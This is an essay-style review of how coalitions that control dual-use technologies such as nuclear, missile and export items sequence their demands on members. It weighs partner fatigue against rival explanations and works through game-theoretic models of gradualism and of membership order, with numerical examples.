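# Sequencing of demands in coalitions that regulate a dual-use technology

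## What coalitions ask of their members, and how to tell that they asked too much

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs, and a rocket that lifts a satellite can carry a warhead. Governments that worry about such a technology can rarely ban it outright, because their own industries rely on it. Instead, they control who may buy it, inspect what people do with it, or agree on how far to develop it. They mostly do this in coalitions, which have to decide what to ask of their members first, what to leave for later and how fast to raise the demands. Governments that want joint rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now face the same choice, and they began with a series of summits.

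Coalition members act together because a buyer whom one country turns away can go to another. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) takes a rough threshold from trade theory: when goods from different producers are much alike, a country can worsen a buyer's terms of trade by itself only if it holds more than half of the productive capacity. Grain is not a dual-use technology, but it shows the mechanism clearly. When President Carter embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan, the other large exporters promised to hold back too. Within days Moscow offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina sold, others followed, and in 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million metric tons.

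In a 2018 statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the US Congress declared that multilateral export controls are the most effective and that unilateral controls on items buyers can easily find abroad generally work less well. Western states had acted on that principle since 1949, when they founded a committee, CoCom, to coordinate their exports to the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the policy to NATO's plan to offset larger Warsaw Pact forces with better technology. Today, four informal supplier groups do much of this coordination. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described them in a June 2026 backgrounder: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group for chemical and biological items (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional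 arms and related dual-use goods (1996). All four decide by consensus, and many states outside them copy their control lists.

Usually one member of a coalition, the lead state, proposes most of the restrictions and presses the others, its partners, to accept them. A demand is a specific change in conduct that the coalition asks of its members. The coalition tightens when members accept a stricter demand and carry it out, and it stalls when proposals fail or when members agree to them and then do nothing.

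### What there is to ask for

The easiest demand to meet is a statement of principle, which requires only a signature. Next is information sharing, as when Wassenaar members compare notes on new technologies that worry them. Export bans require members to give up sales. Demands for domestic rules affect a state's own law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, for example, obliges states to regulate trade in items that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Inspections give outsiders access, as when the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the civilian reactors of states without nuclear weapons. The hardest demands are usually limits on a state's own development, such as the caps on battleships that the naval powers accepted at Washington in 1922. The ranking is loose, since an export ban is no burden to a country that does not make the banned item.

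Four things can change from one demand to the next, and a coalition may move one while leaving the others alone.

- Depth is how far an agreement makes members depart from what they would do without it. American and Soviet negotiators froze the number of land-based missile launchers in 1972; in the START treaty of 1991 they cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent.
- Breadth is how many states, and how much of the relevant capacity, the agreement covers. India and Mexico, once sceptical of the supplier groups, later joined one or more of them.
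- Verification is how members check on one another. It can go down as well as up: the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for intrusive inspections that ended after a set period, while the ban itself stayed.
- Subject matter is what the rules are about. Supplier states took up nuclear exports in 1975, chemical and biological ones a decade later, and missiles two years after that.

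Depth is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what states would have done without the agreement, which nobody observes. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which gave the term this meaning, suggests estimating that baseline from states' position at signing or from the trend before it. By that measure, some celebrated agreements look shallow. The SALT II treaty allowed the number of nuclear weapons on each side to grow by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides had planned anyway. States made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals codified in the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. A coalition can therefore add clauses for years without getting any deeper. Downs and his co-authors concede that even START's depth is hard to estimate, because the baseline comes from a Soviet political system that was about to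 disappear.

### Fatigue and its rivals

Partner fatigue is a decline in a partner's willingness to comply caused by the number or growth of earlier demands. A fatigued partner refuses a tenth request that it would have accepted as the first, even though the threat, the cost of complying and the government in office are the same.

Some writers claim more loosely that repeated demands wear allies out. *The Alliance Tax* (2026), a China Focus essay by Hanyue Zhang, a doctoral student in political science, makes a strong version of this claim. Zhang argues that each round of American technology restrictions against China adds to the costs that allies bear, until they begin to hedge against the United States. The leading example is Canada, which arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018, suffered Chinese retaliation for years, and agreed in January 2026 to cut its tariff on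 Chinese electric cars from 100 to 6.1 percent in return for relief on canola. This history doesn't show that fatigue led to the deal. China had put tariffs of about 84 percent on Canadian canola seed, which made siding with Washington more expensive, and the prime minister who made the deal had been in office for less than a year. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly writes that the gap between ambition and enforcement in Western sanctions grows more evident with each new package, but overstretched customs offices could produce that gap as easily as weary governments.

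Fatigue has several rivals, and each leaves somewhat different marks.

The demand may have been too costly whenever it was made. Downs and his co-authors work through a case in which two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider matching cuts. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so deeper cuts need longer retaliation to hold them in place. Two periods of retaliation can protect a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, given the weight the example puts on the future. A coalition that moved through cuts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent would therefore fail at the fourth step. From outside, the failure would look like fatigue, but a 40 percent cut would have failed on the first day too. Costs also fall unevenly. Economists writing for CEPR, a European research network, estimate that the 2014 sanctions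 on Russia cost small members such as Malta, Estonia and Latvia relatively more, while their part in the sanctions added little to Russia's losses. Where cost is the explanation, refusals should cluster among members like these, however many demands each has already met. Estonia and Latvia, which border Russia, stayed in the coalition, so a strong enough sense of threat can outweigh a high cost.

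Partners may loosen their restrictions because the threat has faded or the coalition has got what it wanted, rather than because it asked too much of them. Most of the states that imposed sanctions on South Africa over apartheid kept them until the system was gone and then dropped them. In such cases, partners loosen their restrictions at about the same time, including late joiners who have faced too few demands to tire of them.

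A change of government can also explain why a member drops a restriction, and its date is known. Ronald Reagan promised during his campaign to end the grain embargo on the Soviet Union, and he lifted it three months after taking office. But this explanation isn't always separate from fatigue. If voters remove a government because they resent an ally's repeated demands, fatigue has taken effect through the election.

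The United States, as the lead state, may have broken its own rule. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (CSIS, 2026) describes how it restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear security use, during its 2025 trade fight with China, then lifted the restriction as part of a truce. The CSIS analysts write that allies who watch this fear being left exposed if Washington asks them to join a control and later trades it away. A partner with that fear might refuse even Washington's first request, but might agree to one from a different lead state.

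Finally, a unanimity rule can give one member a veto. Russia belongs to three of the four supplier groups and has used its position to block new items on their lists. According to SIPRI, Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, but controls that members discussed there on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing have since become national and EU law. At least some governments were therefore still willing to adopt new controls. The veto is only part of the explanation, however. According to CSIS, Wassenaar's output had already dropped sharply after 2018, when Congress told the Commerce Department to act quickly on its own, and even in normal times a new control takes about three years to pass.

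A coalition can also stall when every member wants a deal. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, splits cooperation into two stages, in which states bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it. In Fearon's model, two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each has its own favourite and waits for the other to give in. The more they care about the future, the longer both hold out, since the winner enjoys the better terms for longer. A partner that blocks the next demand for two years may therefore be doing so because it expects to live under the rule for decades. Such a partner should settle once the terms improve, but a tired partner may do the same, so this rival explanation is the hardest to rule out.

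### Requests that leave no record

If a coalition has raised its demands five times and its partners have agreed each time, this does not show that gradual escalation works, because lead states choose when to ask and may wait until they expect agreement.

Downs and his co-authors explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts in rehearsal time did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that cut none, and counts about the same small number of wrong notes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that practiced less may have picked easier music. States pick their treaties in the same way, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they signed agreements they could already keep. Fearon finds a similar selection effect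 at the earlier stage of negotiation. Governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the talks scholars can study are mostly the promising ones.

Suppose a lead state wants its partners to adopt ten stricter rules, of which they would accept four. Its diplomats sound them out in private and then formally propose five. The public record shows four acceptances and one refusal, but if the state had proposed all ten, the record would show six refusals. The state proposed the four accepted rules because its partners were already willing to adopt them, so the escalation may have contributed nothing.

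This selection can also hide fatigue. If the lead state notices that its partners are tired, it stops asking, and the record shows a quiet period instead of refusals. But the bias can instead make coalitions look less successful than they are. A September 2026 brief from IAI, the Italian institute of international affairs, points out that studies of imposed sanctions miss threats that worked without being carried out.

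The best remedy is to look for the failures. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, adding original data on failed talks to a database of concluded treaties. Comparing the two, he found that tying an offer on trade to the alliance substantially raised the chance of agreement, which he could not have learned from signed treaties alone. The discussion of Poast's later book in *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021) brings out two limits of this method. The data begin when negotiations begin, so they omit requests that a government considered but dropped beforehand. Kim adds that a state desperate for an alliance will propose terms close to what the others want, which makes talks look more harmonious than they were.

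### Four questions for any coalition

No single case can solve these problems, but asking the same questions about every case at least makes it harder to credit the order of demands with an outcome that had another cause.

1. What did the coalition ask for at each step? The answer should keep depth, breadth, verification and subject matter apart, and should compare each demand with what partners were already doing.
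2. What did it offer in return? A side payment may be money, market access, technology or an exemption. If the payments grew along with the demands, the partners' continued assent reveals little about whether the sequence was a good one.
3. What trigger event came before? After a weapons test, an invasion or an accident, members may accept in weeks what they had resisted for years, whatever they had agreed to earlier.
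4. Who refused or left, and why? Much depends on the outside option, meaning what a partner gets if it says no. This is awkward to measure. Kim notes that Poast judged it in his case studies by how leaders saw their alternatives, and in his statistics by whether a state already had another alliance, and that the two methods classify the Anglo-German talks of 1901 differently.

The grain embargo, though short, answers all four. Carter's government asked the other exporters only once, and only to limit their sales and not fill the gap. According to Drezner, it offered them nothing to offset the Soviet premium. The trigger was the invasion of Afghanistan. Argentina left first, for the money, and in April 1980 signed a deal guaranteeing the Soviet Union grain for five years. Australia and then Canada followed once they saw a competitor profiting from their restraint, and little of the coalition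 remained by the time the United States gave up. There had been no earlier round of demands to tire the members.

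## Models of raising demands step by step

In the simplest account of a coalition, the order of demands does not affect whether a partner stays. The partner subtracts the burden of every demand it has accepted from the value of membership, and stays as long as the result is worth at least as much as its outside option. For example, if membership is worth 10 to a partner and leaving is worth 2, it will accept a total burden of up to 8. If the lead state makes four demands with burdens of 3, 3, 2 and 1, the total is 9 and the partner leaves, regardless of their order. The order determines only which demand prompts it to leave. If the lightest comes last, the partner leaves over a demand it would have readily accepted as a first request.

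Such a partner looks tired when it refuses the last of four demands, but it would also have refused all four as a single package, and it would accept the last one if the coalition dropped any of the others. A model of fatigue has to include an additional burden, which can be a political burden for each separate request, such as another fight in parliament or another quarrel with the same exporters. Suppose each request adds 0.5 to the burden of its content, and the content of the four demands adds up to 7. The partner stays if the demands come as one package, for a total of 7.5, but leaves if they come as four requests, for a total of 9. A lead state whose partner tires in this way should make few requests and include a lot in each.

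The main models of step-by-step cooperation leave that price out. In these models, order matters instead because early steps show whether a partner is reliable, some steps are hard to undo, firms and voters adapt to steps already taken, and a partner's answer to the current demand depends on the next one it expects.

### Small stakes as a test of reliability

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a long partnership between two players who have doubts about each other. They jointly set the stakes, which can change over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Good types could sustain cooperation if everyone's interests were known, but bad types eventually cheat. Watson found that if the stakes start small and grow, two good types can always build lasting cooperation, however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. The players can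 revise their plan as they learn, and a strong condition on these revisions leaves only one path. *Starting Small and Commitment*, which Watson circulated the same year and published in 2002, looks instead for the paths that serve the players best. These generally start small as well, but bad types reveal themselves sooner.

A later version comes closer to a coalition with a lead state. In Hua and Watson's (2022) *Starting small in project choice*, one player, the principal, chooses the stakes in each period, and the other, the agent, then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal ends the relationship, and the agent gains some multiple of the stakes while the principal loses another multiple. Only the agent knows its own multiple. If the principal knew it too, small steps would be pointless, because with a modest multiple both players do best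 at full stakes from the first period, and with a large one no cooperation can last. Small steps are useful because the principal doesn't know it. If she could choose only between full stakes and none, and reliable agents were rare enough, she would never begin.

She cannot raise the stakes as fast as she likes, though, because a cheat who expects much higher stakes soon will behave well until they arrive. An invented example shows how tight the limit is. Cheating at stakes s brings a partner k·s and ends the relationship. One more round of cooperation brings it s, and it values a gain in the next round at a fraction δ of the same gain now. If it cooperates once more and then cheats at the next round's stakes, s′, it gets s + δ·k·s′. It prefers to cheat now, and so reveals itself, only if

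s′/s ≤ (k − 1)/(δk).

With k = 3 and δ = 0.5, the cheat strikes at once, while little is at risk, if each round's stakes are at most 1.33 times the last. If they grow faster, it waits. With δ = 0.9 the limit falls to 0.74, so the partner would cheat now only if the stakes were about to drop by 26% or more, and it waits while they rise. It may well never cheat, because cooperating forever at constant stakes is worth s/(1 − δ), or 10s, against 3s for cheating. A partner this patient would gain by cheating at constant stakes only if its k were above 10. With k = 12 the limit is 1.02, so it cheats at once if the stakes grow by 2% or less each round.

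Raising the stakes tenfold without giving the cheat a reason to wait takes about 8 rounds in the impatient case and about 125 in the patient one. Governments that plan for decades are therefore hard to screen, and a coalition that doubles its demands every year learns little about them from perfect compliance.

Hua and Watson also show that the principal may not want to expose cheats early. If her loss from a betrayal is greater than any cheat's gain, she prefers a path on which all the cheats betray her in the first period. If her loss is smaller than even the least tempted cheat's gain, she prefers that they all wait until the stakes are near their peak. Either way, she will be tempted to change the plan. For example, once the cheats have left in the first period, she will want to jump to full stakes in the second, and cheats who foresee the jump will not betray her in the first. When the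 principal can revise the plan in this way, the stakes rise gradually to the maximum and the most tempted agents drop out first. A lead state with a reputation for impatience would gain little by announcing a slow timetable.

Small steps can also reveal a partner's ability rather than its honesty. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes firms from rich countries that place a trial order with a supplier in a poorer one to find out whether it can do the work. Similarly, a coalition might start with a narrow licensing duty to see whether a partner's customs service can handle it. If it can't, training will help more than a threat.

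In these models, players do not grow tired of repeated demands. A partner that has kept its word through many slow rounds is more likely to be reliable, so breaches should become rarer as the stakes rise. Economists have tested parts of this in laboratory games. The models are hard to apply to coalitions because in them higher stakes benefit both players, so a reliable partner welcomes the next step. A state that must give up another export market may be worse off after the step, however much it trusts the others.

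### Steps that members cannot take back

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) model two players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. Each player benefits from the other's cooperation but loses from its own. Their examples include disarmament, since a state may find it difficult to rebuild complex weapons it has destroyed, and fishing states that scrap their boats.

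Normally a state can punish a cheating partner by taking back its own concessions. In this model it can only refuse to make further ones, and that threat works only while there are further concessions to make. The states therefore can't jump to full cooperation, because they would have nothing left to withhold. There also can't be a last step, because each state would skip it and let the other take it alone. Cooperation rises in every period towards a level that it never reaches.

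That level is often below the best one. Suppose each player's payoff is the other's level minus half the square of its own, so both do best at a level of 1. With δ = 0.8, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and is still below 0.7 after ten rounds. It approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it. In this example the ceiling always equals δ, so more patient players get closer to 1 but never reach it. The path stops short because, near the best level, another joint step brings almost no benefit, while a player who skips its own share of the step still gains noticeably.

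The outcome is starker when benefits rise in a straight line up to a target. If each of two players gets 60 cents from every dollar that either puts into a shared project, they can get as close to the target as they like when δ is above 0.67, but they contribute nothing when it is below that.

In both examples each step is smaller than the one before, whereas stakes in Watson's models can grow by a steady percentage until they reach their maximum. A coalition on the Lockwood–Thomas path would look exhausted to outsiders, because each round would yield less than the last until the increases were too small to notice, but its members would be as willing to cooperate as ever.

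Lockwood and Thomas found that a little reversibility helps players cooperate. It makes cheating more profitable, because a player who cheats can cut its cooperation as well as freeze it, but it also makes punishment harsher, and the second effect is larger. If players can take back any fixed share of what they have given, and are patient enough, they can go to full cooperation at once. This suggests a drawback of lock-in rules, the voting or renewal rules that make an accepted demand hard to reverse. Such rules stop a partner from backing out, but they also stop the others from retaliating. A government can lift an export ban in a day, so by this reasoning patient states have no need to build one up slowly. However, as Lockwood and Thomas acknowledge, the model assumes that the players are alike, and a lead state and its partners seldom are.

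### Interests that shift between steps

Governments have cut tariffs in slow stages since 1947 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), even though they can always raise them again. Lockwood and Thomas therefore point to a different explanation for trade, which several economists developed in the 1990s. Full free trade can't hold at first because governments are too tempted to restore protection. A partial cut moves workers out of the protected industry. In Robert Staiger's version, workers who leave may lose the skills that made them productive there, so fewer people would gain if the tariff returned, and governments can safely make the next cut. The 40 percent cut that was too deep at any point in the example from Downs and his co-authors might therefore hold as a fourth step, if the first three had weakened the temptation to cheat.

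A similar argument exists for climate policy, though without a formal model. Magill (2016) reports in *Could Baby Steps Be the Best Global Climate Strategy?* that the international relations scholars Robert Keohane and David Victor argued for small steps. Victor said that as countries develop and test cleaner technology together, people learn what deep cuts really cost, and much of the opposition fades. Stacy VanDeveer, a political scientist who commented on the paper, agreed that progress would probably be incremental but thought it would achieve little unless it sped up.

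The same channel can work against a coalition. The tariff models assume that the losers leave the industry, but an exporter that loses one market to a security ban may stay in business and hire lobbyists, and then each step makes the next one harder. This kind of domestic political fatigue should make partners resist new demands mainly when those demands affect industries that earlier ones hurt, and less when they affect other firms.

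### Holding out and holding back

Small steps also give partners reasons to concede less. In Fearon's model of two states holding out for different deals, every year without agreement costs them something. Write x and y for the value a state puts on its preferred deal and on the other one, c₁ and c₂ for the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and r for the rate at which they discount the future, which is low when they care about it a great deal. If neither gives in at once, the expected time to agreement is

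(x − y) / (r·[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon's example sets x at 1, y at 0, both costs at 5 and r at 10 percent a year. The expected wait for a deal is one year, and the chance of a deal within that year is 63 percent. If r is 5 percent, the wait doubles. The wait grows with the gap between the two deals and shrinks when going without a deal is more painful. States that expect an agreement to lapse soon should settle faster.

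States should therefore bargain harder over the founding rules of a regime than over particular agreements within it, because the founding rules will bind them for longer. Early demands would then be the hardest to win, whereas fatigue would make later ones harder. Fearon mentions that in talks among many states, the others can counter a holdout by going ahead without it. France and Germany made this threat in the negotiations over the Single European Act, saying they would form their own free trade area each time talks with Britain stalled.

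Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War arms race. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave Washington "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles was willing to pay for an arms race in the hope of better terms later. The case is suggestive at best, since Fearon accepts that poor monitoring also obstructed serious talks in the 1950s. The model is also fragile because it allows only two possible deals. When states can agree on a deal between the two, theory gives no clear answer about whether patience causes delay.

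A partner may also concede little because it expects further rounds. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Backward Stealing and Forward Manipulation in the WTO*, study a country that negotiates over tariffs with two trading partners, one after the other. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, the second partner also receives any tariff cut granted to the first, without having to concede anything in return. The country therefore keeps its tariff high in the first deal. Both it and the first partner can gain from this, because the second partner then faces worse terms if it refuses to deal. They call this forward manipulation. In the opposite problem, backward stealing, the later deal takes value away from the first partner. Their remedy relies on existing trade rules. Rights to renegotiate reduce the influence of an early deal on later partners, and the norm of reciprocity protects the early ones.

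In *Gradualism in the GATT*, Chan (2019) uses this idea to explain why tariffs fell so slowly at first. In Chan's basic model, a country asks its first partner for tariff cuts, offers something else in return and saves its own tariff cut for the final stage. If it has little else to offer, or if the talks are likely to collapse, it cuts its tariff a little at each stage. John Evans, a former American negotiator, said that a country's tariff "has value as bargaining counter in future rounds".

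The GATT's tariff cuts fit this account. Governments bargained item by item in the first five rounds, and the four rounds after the opening one at Geneva lowered tariffs by a total of only 14 percent. Governments then switched to across-the-board formulas, and the Kennedy Round of 1963–67 and the Tokyo Round of 1973–79 cut tariffs by 38 and 33 percent. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the new method from that of everything else that changed between the 1950s and the 1960s. The bargaining records are also evidence against the account. *Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2020) examines the declassified files of the Torquay Round of 1950–51, one of the four slow rounds, and finds signs that governments were not behaving strategically. It suggests that this was because the GATT emphasized equal treatment and reciprocity. Forward manipulation may thus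 be a real temptation that good rules can remove, in which case it doesn't explain why the Torquay Round achieved so little.

In a coalition without such rules, a partner that expects a series of demands has a similar motive. If it agrees to everything, it will have nothing left to trade for further side payments, so it is reluctant to grant even small requests.

### How to tell which model fits a refusal

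In several of these models, a partner can give less and less, or a coalition can stall, even if no one has grown tired. The models differ in where they predict these problems will appear and in what evidence would count against each model.

| Model | What could pass for fatigue | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Refusal once total costs pass a limit, perhaps over a minor item | A partner accepts a set of demands as one package but refuses the same set in instalments |
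| Watson | Very little: the most tempted partners go first and the rest stay | Partners with a long clean record cheat after a small increase, though cheating pays no better than before |
| Lockwood and Thomas | Ever smaller steps that end short of the goal | Members carry out a final step that nobody can undo, or move just as slowly when steps are easy to reverse |
| Shifting interests | Resistance from industries that earlier demands hurt | Deeper steps hold even though early ones left the temptation to cheat as strong as before |
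| Fearon | Long deadlock, worst over founding and permanent rules | Temporary measures take as long to agree as permanent ones |
| Bagwell and Staiger, Chan | Small concessions while more rounds lie ahead | Partners concede no more in a round that they know to be the last |

The models disagree most about how partners respond when the lead state credibly announces that its next demand will be the last. Under forward manipulation, partners should make their largest concessions, because they no longer have a reason to hold anything back. If each step is irreversible, as in Lockwood and Thomas, partners should fail to carry out the last step, because no later step remains for the others to withhold. If partners tire of repeated demands, they should concede least, because the last request comes on top of all the earlier ones. Lead states can seldom promise convincingly that they will never ask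 again, so clear cases of a final round will be rare.

States that join a coalition late allow a comparison between demands made as a package and demands made in instalments, because they have to accept all the accumulated demands at once, while the founders met them one at a time. If late joiners keep to rules that founders with similar costs and fears have begun to evade, a plausible reason is that the founders faced more separate requests. This isn't proof, because late joiners knew the full list of demands when they applied, and the states that disliked it stayed out.

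## Models of which members to admit first

In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended that a group begin with the few states that want the deepest agreement and admit the others later. They argued that this group would end up with a deeper agreement than one that admits everyone at the start, because states that join late take on rules they had no part in writing. On this view, the lead state has to decide whom to ask first, as well as what to ask for.

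### Starting with the keenest states

Downs and his co-authors place states along a line according to the depth of cooperation each prefers. A state likes a rule less the further it lies from that point, whether stricter or laxer. All members follow the same rule, which they choose by a two-thirds vote, and less willing states stay outside until they are readier to accept it. The model uses voting for simplicity, because free bargaining looked too complex to model. Fifty states, they point out, could form more than two million different groups of five.

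Gilligan (2004) illustrates the effect in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* with eleven states that vote by simple majority. If all eleven join, they adopt the rule that the sixth-strictest state prefers, because that state is the median. If only the five strictest join, they adopt the rule that the third-strictest prefers.

In an invented example with five states, starting with a smaller group leads to a stricter agreement that all five still join. A prefers a depth of 10, B 9, C 7, D 6 and E 5, and a state without an agreement gets 0. If all five join at once and decide by simple majority, they settle on 7, because C, D and E would vote down anything stricter and A, B and C anything laxer. If A, B and C start alone, they settle on 9, and D and E must then choose between a rule of 9 and no agreement. Both join, because 9 is closer than 0 to the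 depth they prefer (3 away rather than 6 for D, and 4 rather than 5 for E).

Once C, D and E are admitted, they can vote. Under simple majority, they outnumber A and B and bring the rule back to 7, so the head start has no lasting effect. Under a two-thirds requirement, a change needs four of the five votes, so they fall one short and the rule stays at 9. The gain therefore depends on how many votes a change requires as much as on the order of entry.

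The same lock-in rule would preserve a weak initial standard. If C, D and E founded the group, they would settle on 6. A and B would join, since 6 is better than nothing, but A, B and C would have only three votes for a stricter standard, so the group would stay at 6.

Founders who can't agree on a lock-in rule could stop at four members. With D inside and E outside, a vote to lower the rule from 9 would split two against two and fail. A strict founding rule also keeps some states out permanently. In this example, a state accepts any rule up to twice its preferred depth, so a state that preferred 4 would join at 7 but not at 9.

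A lead state with enough control over the agenda could avoid starting with a core. All five states prefer 9 to nothing, so B could propose 9 to everyone on the first day, with four votes needed for any later change, and refuse to discuss anything else. Starting with a core helps a lead state whose partners would not believe that refusal.

Gilligan points out that a deep agreement among a few states isn't necessarily better than a shallower one among more, because it gives up whatever the excluded states would have done. If the five states are alike, three at a depth of 9 contribute a total of 27, while all five at a depth of 7 contribute 35. Starting with three does better only if the other two join later and the depth stays at 9, for a total of 45.

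### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan's main objection is to the common rule. Adding a reluctant state makes an agreement shallower only because everyone has to meet the same standard, and many agreements don't work that way. In Gilligan's own model each state gets its own limit. The states pollute a shared body of water, and each would like the others not to pollute at all. If state i would like to emit zᵢ and actually emits xᵢ, its loss is

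(xᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ xⱼ², summed over all the other states j.

One state, chosen at random, proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites. If any invited state refuses, everyone goes on polluting for that period, and a new draw decides who proposes next. If all accept and one later exceeds its limit, the others punish it by returning to their old pollution levels for a time. The proposer offers each state just enough to make it sign and keep it from cheating.

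Gilligan works through a case in which four states each want to emit 1 unit and a fifth, the heavy polluter, wants to emit 2. The table shows how much each emits.

| | Proposer | Three other light polluters, each | Heavy polluter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty among all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| Treaty without the heavy polluter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |

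Leaving out the reluctant heavy polluter makes the other members cut their emissions less in total. When the heavy polluter cuts its emissions, states that had just enough reason to sign now have more than enough, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts. Those cuts benefit the other members too, which lets the proposer ask for still more. Allowing the light polluters to emit more would not help recruit the heavy one, which wants a generous limit for itself and strict limits for its neighbours.

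Some agreements need the same policy for every member. Countries in a monetary union share a money supply, and there was talk of a "hard core" going ahead when Europe formed its union. The European Community's common external tariff obliged some members to raise their duties on American frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. By contrast, the GATT let its members keep different tariffs. It opened in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies, including India, which was among the most protectionist states. The Montreal Protocol also let its members pollute at different levels. These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, and Gilligan concedes that trade fits the model imperfectly, because a country can charge outsiders a higher tariff but can't direct more of its pollution at them.

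Gilligan describes a model by London, Slantchev and Stone in which a dominant state creates the trade-off itself by asking every member for the same percentage of its national income. Small states are unwilling to pay as large a percentage as big ones, so the dominant state may leave some of them out to get more from the rest.

Even with separate limits, a state can do better by staying outside. The heavy polluter's loss is 0.74 as a member of the five-state treaty and 0.55 as an outsider to the four-state one. It signs because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal blocks the whole treaty, which would leave it with a loss of 4. Gilligan acknowledges this assumption as a limitation, since real treaties usually come into force without every relevant state.

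### Benefits that outsiders don't get

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) combined economic theory with simulations and found that, without penalties on outsiders, the only stable climate coalitions are those whose members make minimal emissions cuts. Small trade penalties on outsiders can make a large coalition with deep cuts stable. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, reported in *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) that Nordhaus compared a treaty with such penalties to a club whose members "get certain benefits, for a certain cost". He attributed weak participation in the previous climate treaty to the lack of any penalty for dropping out.

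In Gilligan's example, a small penalty can be enough to bring in the heavy polluter. It gains 0.19 by staying out, so any penalty that hurts it by more than 0.19 would make it join on the terms of the five-state treaty. As an outsider, it gains much more, 3.45, from the others having a treaty instead of none.

The example with states A to E avoided this problem by assuming that staying out was worth nothing to E, which is why E accepted a rule of 9. If the restraint of A, B and C made E safer whether or not it joined, E would prefer to stay out and benefit without restraining itself. A keen core therefore attracts others only if it can withhold something from states that stay out. A few small, enthusiastic states have no large market to close, and a big outsider can answer their tariffs with its own. A club needs founders with economic weight, even if they want shallower commitments than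 some of the states left waiting.

### Whom to approach first

In diplomacy, a lead state may approach governments in a different order from the one in which they join. James Sebenius, a professor at Harvard Business School, advises negotiators to plan the order of approach backwards. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, a 2009 adaptation of his work, warns against the rule of thumb of approaching allies first. When the United States assembled a coalition against Iraq after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, Israel looked like its strongest ally in the region. Washington relied on Israel's tacit support but kept it out of the coalition, because its formal membership might have deterred many Arab states from joining.

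To plan backwards, a negotiator lists the possible parties, their interests and their outside options, and estimates what it would take to win each one over and what each would add. The negotiator then works out who influences whom, picks the party hardest to persuade, and asks which earlier agreements would make it most likely to accept. The negotiator repeats this question for those agreements until reaching a party that can be approached today.

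Suppose a lead state wants a ban on exporting a machine tool. X makes most of these tools and will refuse unless its rival Y accepts the ban too. Y usually follows the position of Z, a neighbour with no machine-tool industry. The lead state should talk to Z first, although Z's signature alone would change nothing. Downs and his co-authors would rank the three by how deep an agreement each wants, which might put Z first too, for a different reason. If Z were influential but indifferent to the ban, only Sebenius's method would put it first.

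The order in which members are approached also affects how much each is paid. Chen and Zápal (2019) model a leader who buys votes in a legislature one at a time with up-front payments. The members she approaches in an early phase are indispensable, so she has to compensate them fully. Later she can do without any particular member, and she offers each close to nothing. This suggests that partners should ask for side payments early. But the result depends on the leader not needing every vote. In a group that decides by consensus, each member remains indispensable to the end, and the last one to agree may be in the strongest position to ask for more.

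The order of negotiations that a lead state prefers may not be the best one for the coalition as a whole. In *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, Reisinger and Münster study a negotiator who deals with two parties in turn, where the outcome with one affects the other. The total gain is highest if she starts with the party that has more bargaining strength. She chooses that order herself if one party's deal harms the other, but often prefers the less efficient order if the deal benefits the other. A security coalition fits the second case when one supplier's restraint makes another country safer, so a lead state may start with its weaker partner and reduce the total gain.

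### Where dual-use technologies break the models

Every state counts the same in the voting models, but the states that most want to restrict a technology may not make it, and may even want the restriction because they would lose nothing by it. Suppose D and E account for 80 percent of world production in the five-state example, and A, B and C for the rest. A core of A, B and C with a rule of 9 then covers a fifth of production. Weighted by production, its depth is 1.8, compared with 7 if all five join at once. D and E are also less likely to join later, because they can sell to the buyers the core has turned away, which makes their outside option worth more than 0.

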